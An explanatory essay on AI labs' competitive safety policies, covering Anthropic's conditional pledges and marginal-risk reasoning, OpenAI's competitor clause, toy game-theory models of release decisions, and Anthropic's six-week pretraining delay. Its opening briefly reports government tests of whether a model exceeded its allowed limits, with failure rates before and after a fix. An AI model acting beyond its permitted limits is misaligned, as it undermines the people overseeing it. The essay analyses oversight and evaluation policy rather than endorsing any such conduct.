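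AISI's tests were valuable because they used a different design and produced a different result. If OpenAI had run the only test of whether Astra stayed within its limits, the public would have seen a fall from 56 per cent to zero and had little reason to doubt it. But AISI did not publish its figures until 25 days after the release began. It also cautions that its methods drew on earlier incidents, and that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

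## Anthropic's 2026 pledges about competitors: when the risk of holding back depends on others

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. If a company holds back for longer, its customers may switch to a rival's model, and the rival may be less careful. How much danger a company prevents by holding back therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

The *absolute risk* from AI is the total chance of a catastrophe. The *marginal risk* of an action is the risk it adds to what others will cause anyway. The two can differ greatly. If five factories already pollute a river so much that swimming in it is very dangerous, a sixth factory that discharges waste there may add very little to the danger.

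### How Anthropic's policy changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, starts from the view that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers.

Anthropic now publishes a list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and a more demanding list that it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For AI systems that could automate AI research, the second list calls for a strong argument that not even teams backed by the most powerful states could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such systems includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development,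 but the company says it can't commit to meeting the second list's standard alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in February. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its stricter safety levels to be easy to reach, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

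### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses to work on safety while others keep training and releasing models with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. The developer that paused would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence how others behave. The world may end up less safe than if the careful developer had carried on. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

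The argument also needs the premise that the lost safety work and influence are worth more than the risk the careful developer would have added by continuing, including by putting pressure on its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's race for the lead induces others to race too, and the safety standards it moves them towards are still far too low.

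RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The argument is that if AI development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60 per cent with somebody else, stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic.

That follows if stopping has no effect on anyone else. But suppose stopping has a chance *s* of leading to a joint slowdown, after which things would go well 90 per cent of the time. The probability that things go well if Anthropic stops is then 0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*), which is more than 0.8 if *s* is above two thirds. So Anthropic should still carry on unless stopping is fairly likely to lead to a joint slowdown, but the answer now depends on how rivals would respond. Competitors will also disagree about figures like the 80 and 60 per cent, and if two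 developers each think they are the safer one, each has the same reason to race.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment with three pledges that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
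| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

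The first two pledges don't cover cases where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

They also apply only to models that Anthropic counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly part of the reason. Outside researchers may already have found something close to the second condition. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate doesn't settle whether the condition has been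 met, because the policy refers to AI capabilities in general and to a baseline without significant help from AI.

The wording also puts the burden of proof on those who argue for delay. Each pledge takes effect only when the evidence is clear or strong, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether that condition is met. When there is doubt, the default is therefore to go ahead, as it was on the night before the Challenger launch.

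The second pledge is especially hard to trigger because it requires strong safety arguments from every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to make such an argument, the chance that all four can is only 41 per cent. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, calls Anthropic's conditional promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. That may be true of the second pledge, but the first doesn't depend on any rival being careful.

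Anthropic might decide to go ahead because others pose similar dangers. If this "marginal risk" reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it themselves. When Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on this reasoning, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

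The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the kind of danger that model poses. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

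OpenAI's clause allows less caution when a rival is careless, so it can lower standards, although the last condition limits how far. A company that only has to stay ahead of its least careful rival has a very low minimum if that rival takes no precautions. Anthropic's second pledge requires more caution when rivals are careful, but Anthropic's competitor pledges set no such minimum for when a rival is careless, so its policy isn't clearly the stricter of the two in that case. Anthropic then relies on the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do.

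### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how absolute and marginal limits work when two developers affect each other. Its figures are invented probabilities of a catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2% | 6% |
| A releases | 6% | 8% |

An absolute limit of 1 per cent forbids every outcome, even the one in which both developers hold back, so like the gardener's standard, it can't help them choose. A limit on the risk from a developer's own model, as in Anthropic's earlier policy, would avoid this problem because a developer that holds back always complies. But the developer would comply even if holding back raised the total risk, which is what Anthropic fears.

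Now suppose that each developer will release its model whenever this adds no more than 3 percentage points to the risk. If both are holding back, a release would add 4 points, so neither releases. If both have released, withdrawing one model would reduce the risk only from 8 to 6 per cent. Each model therefore adds just 2 points, and neither developer withdraws. Both situations are stable, although the risk is four times as high when both have released.

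How the developers start determines which of these outcomes they end up in. If A releases by mistake, it breaks the rule. B may then release too, because the second release adds only 2 points. Once B has released, A's model also adds only 2 points, so A is no longer in breach. The developers' reports about themselves are misleading in another way. Each can truthfully claim to add 2 points, which makes 4 in total, but the two releases together raised the risk by 6.

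If each developer accepts adding less than 2 points, both eventually hold back, whatever the starting point. If each accepts adding 4 or more, both release. Two stable outcomes exist only for allowances in between.

In that middle range, a conditional promise can move both developers to the safer outcome and keep them there. If each promises to hold back as long as the other does, neither has a reason to break the promise. But each must be confident enough that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A's release adds 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q* points on average, which exceeds the allowance of 3 only if *q* is above one half. Two developers who would both prefer to hold back may therefore both release because neither trusts the other enough.

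OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point on 30 November 2026, when they proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they argued that a company that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A shared measure could raise *q*, but OpenAI did not say who would check the figures or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the common standards are meant to stop careful developers from losing out.

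Trust is not enough if the rewards for releasing are large. Suppose each developer values its own release as much as avoiding 5 points of risk. Releasing adds only 2 or 4 points, depending on what the other developer does, so each does better by releasing either way. If both release, each has a net loss of 8 − 5 = 3, which is worse than the loss of 2 if both hold back. A promise can't fix this, because each developer does better by breaking it. An enforceable law could, if the penalty for releasing on one's own outweighed the gain.

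### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who all want to avoid adding risk can misjudge it. If any one of them can release a dangerous model, the one with the most optimistic assessment decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is about 67 per cent.

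The errors may not be independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test and always went wrong together, the chance would be only 20 per cent. Real developers use similar tests but have different models and incentives, so their errors probably overlap only partly.

Marginal reasoning makes a mistake more harmful. In the two-developer game, the chance that at least one developer makes a mistake is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. One mistake allows the other developer to follow, and under the rule, neither then has a reason to go back.

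Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to act less readily on their own judgement than they would if they were alone. The five developers could agree that nobody releases unless a majority considers the models safe. At least three would then have to err for unsafe models to be released, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. A developer that can't arrange a vote can still treat its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger. If four companies with similar models have held back, the fifth should consider what they may have noticed.

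Another remedy is a regulator with the power to block releases. If it also errs 20 per cent of the time, independently of the developers, the probability that a dangerous model is released is about 0.67 × 0.2, or 13 per cent. But the regulator would also block 20 per cent of safe models, which at least one of the five developers would almost certainly have released otherwise. Whether the regulator is worth having depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than the loss of a useful model.

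### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model act in line with human values and intentions) for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

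According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and is moving more than a hundred others.

The company had also held back some finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had limited its employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

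Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic therefore gave up something of value without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei did not present the delay as something the competitor pledges required.

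This narrows the argument against a lone pause but doesn't contradict it. That argument is about falling so far behind that a company loses its influence. Anthropic has just taken a short delay alone and still expects to compete, so it can't use the argument against short delays in general.

The delay can influence other developers only if they believe it is real. A reader called Archimedes asks in response to StanislavKrym's post whether Anthropic might simply be between training runs and using its computers for later stages of training. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run start. But it also reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed in October, already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If so, that is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal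 risks. Outside evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and they could confirm the dates and what the company did with the time.

### How much to slow down

Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading AI company, limits on the pace of AI that companies and governments in democratic countries would set together, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

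In November Amodei added an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposal. Leading developers would have to assess risks before training or using new models, submit to testing by government or licensed testers, and admit outside evaluators. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

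These laws would address problems in the two-developer game that promises can't. Inspectors would give each company better evidence about what the others are doing, and the power to block a model would remove the reward for going ahead while others hold back. But American law can't bind Chinese developers directly, and Amodei relies partly on export controls on chips to preserve the lead that makes a slowdown feasible.

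Some people reject the plan outright. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down, and warns that existing leaders would write the rules and keep new competitors out.

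The first objection is a good reason to let developers appeal and to make regulators publish their reasons. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because the decision would then fall to whichever company is most optimistic. The second objection has some merit. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the rules just as it became a threat to the leaders.

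Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the plan does far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, which would gain only 12 weeks over six generations. The proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is close to the lower end of the time Amodei says he wants. On Häggström's assumption, his criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's experiment than against the proposed law.

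According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI's benefits are great. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, and Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would meet it.

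### "Others will do it anyway"

The most serious objection to marginal reasoning is that it can excuse almost any level of total risk if enough companies take part. Suppose five developers play a larger version of the game, in which the first release again adds 4 points and each later one adds 2. If all five release, the risk rises from 2 to 14 per cent. Yet withdrawing any one model would reduce the risk by only 2 points, so under the 3-point rule no developer has done anything wrong.

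Anthropic's special approval procedure is a partial defence because it requires the company to put the argument in writing and involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. But everyone who approves the argument belongs to the company's own structure. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out too much for readers to judge it.

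The best reply to the objection is that nobody can choose well while ignoring what others will do. A developer has to take account of rival models, just as the rescuers at the mine had to take account of the water. But unlike the water, rivals can respond to the decision. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and a rival's risk is avoidable if the rival would hold back in response to the developer's restraint.

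Suppose that in the two-developer game A has released, and B thinks there is a probability *t* that A would withdraw its model if B held back. The expected risk is then 2*t* + 6(1 − *t*) per cent if B holds back and 8 per cent if B releases. B's release therefore adds 2 + 4*t* percentage points, which is more than the allowance of 3 if *t* is above one quarter. B can justify its release only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that A would carry on anyway, so thinking that A probably would is not enough.

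A developer that sincerely relies on the argument should also be willing to promise in advance to stop if its rivals do, and to let outsiders check that it keeps the promise. A developer that refuses to make this commitment even when its rivals would accept it has some other reason for going ahead. Anthropic's pledges partly meet this standard, but its promise to match careful rivals applies only to future models, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met.

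There is some evidence that developers respond to one another. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023. But a developer loses much less by writing a policy than by giving up a release, and not everyone slowed down in the autumn of 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.
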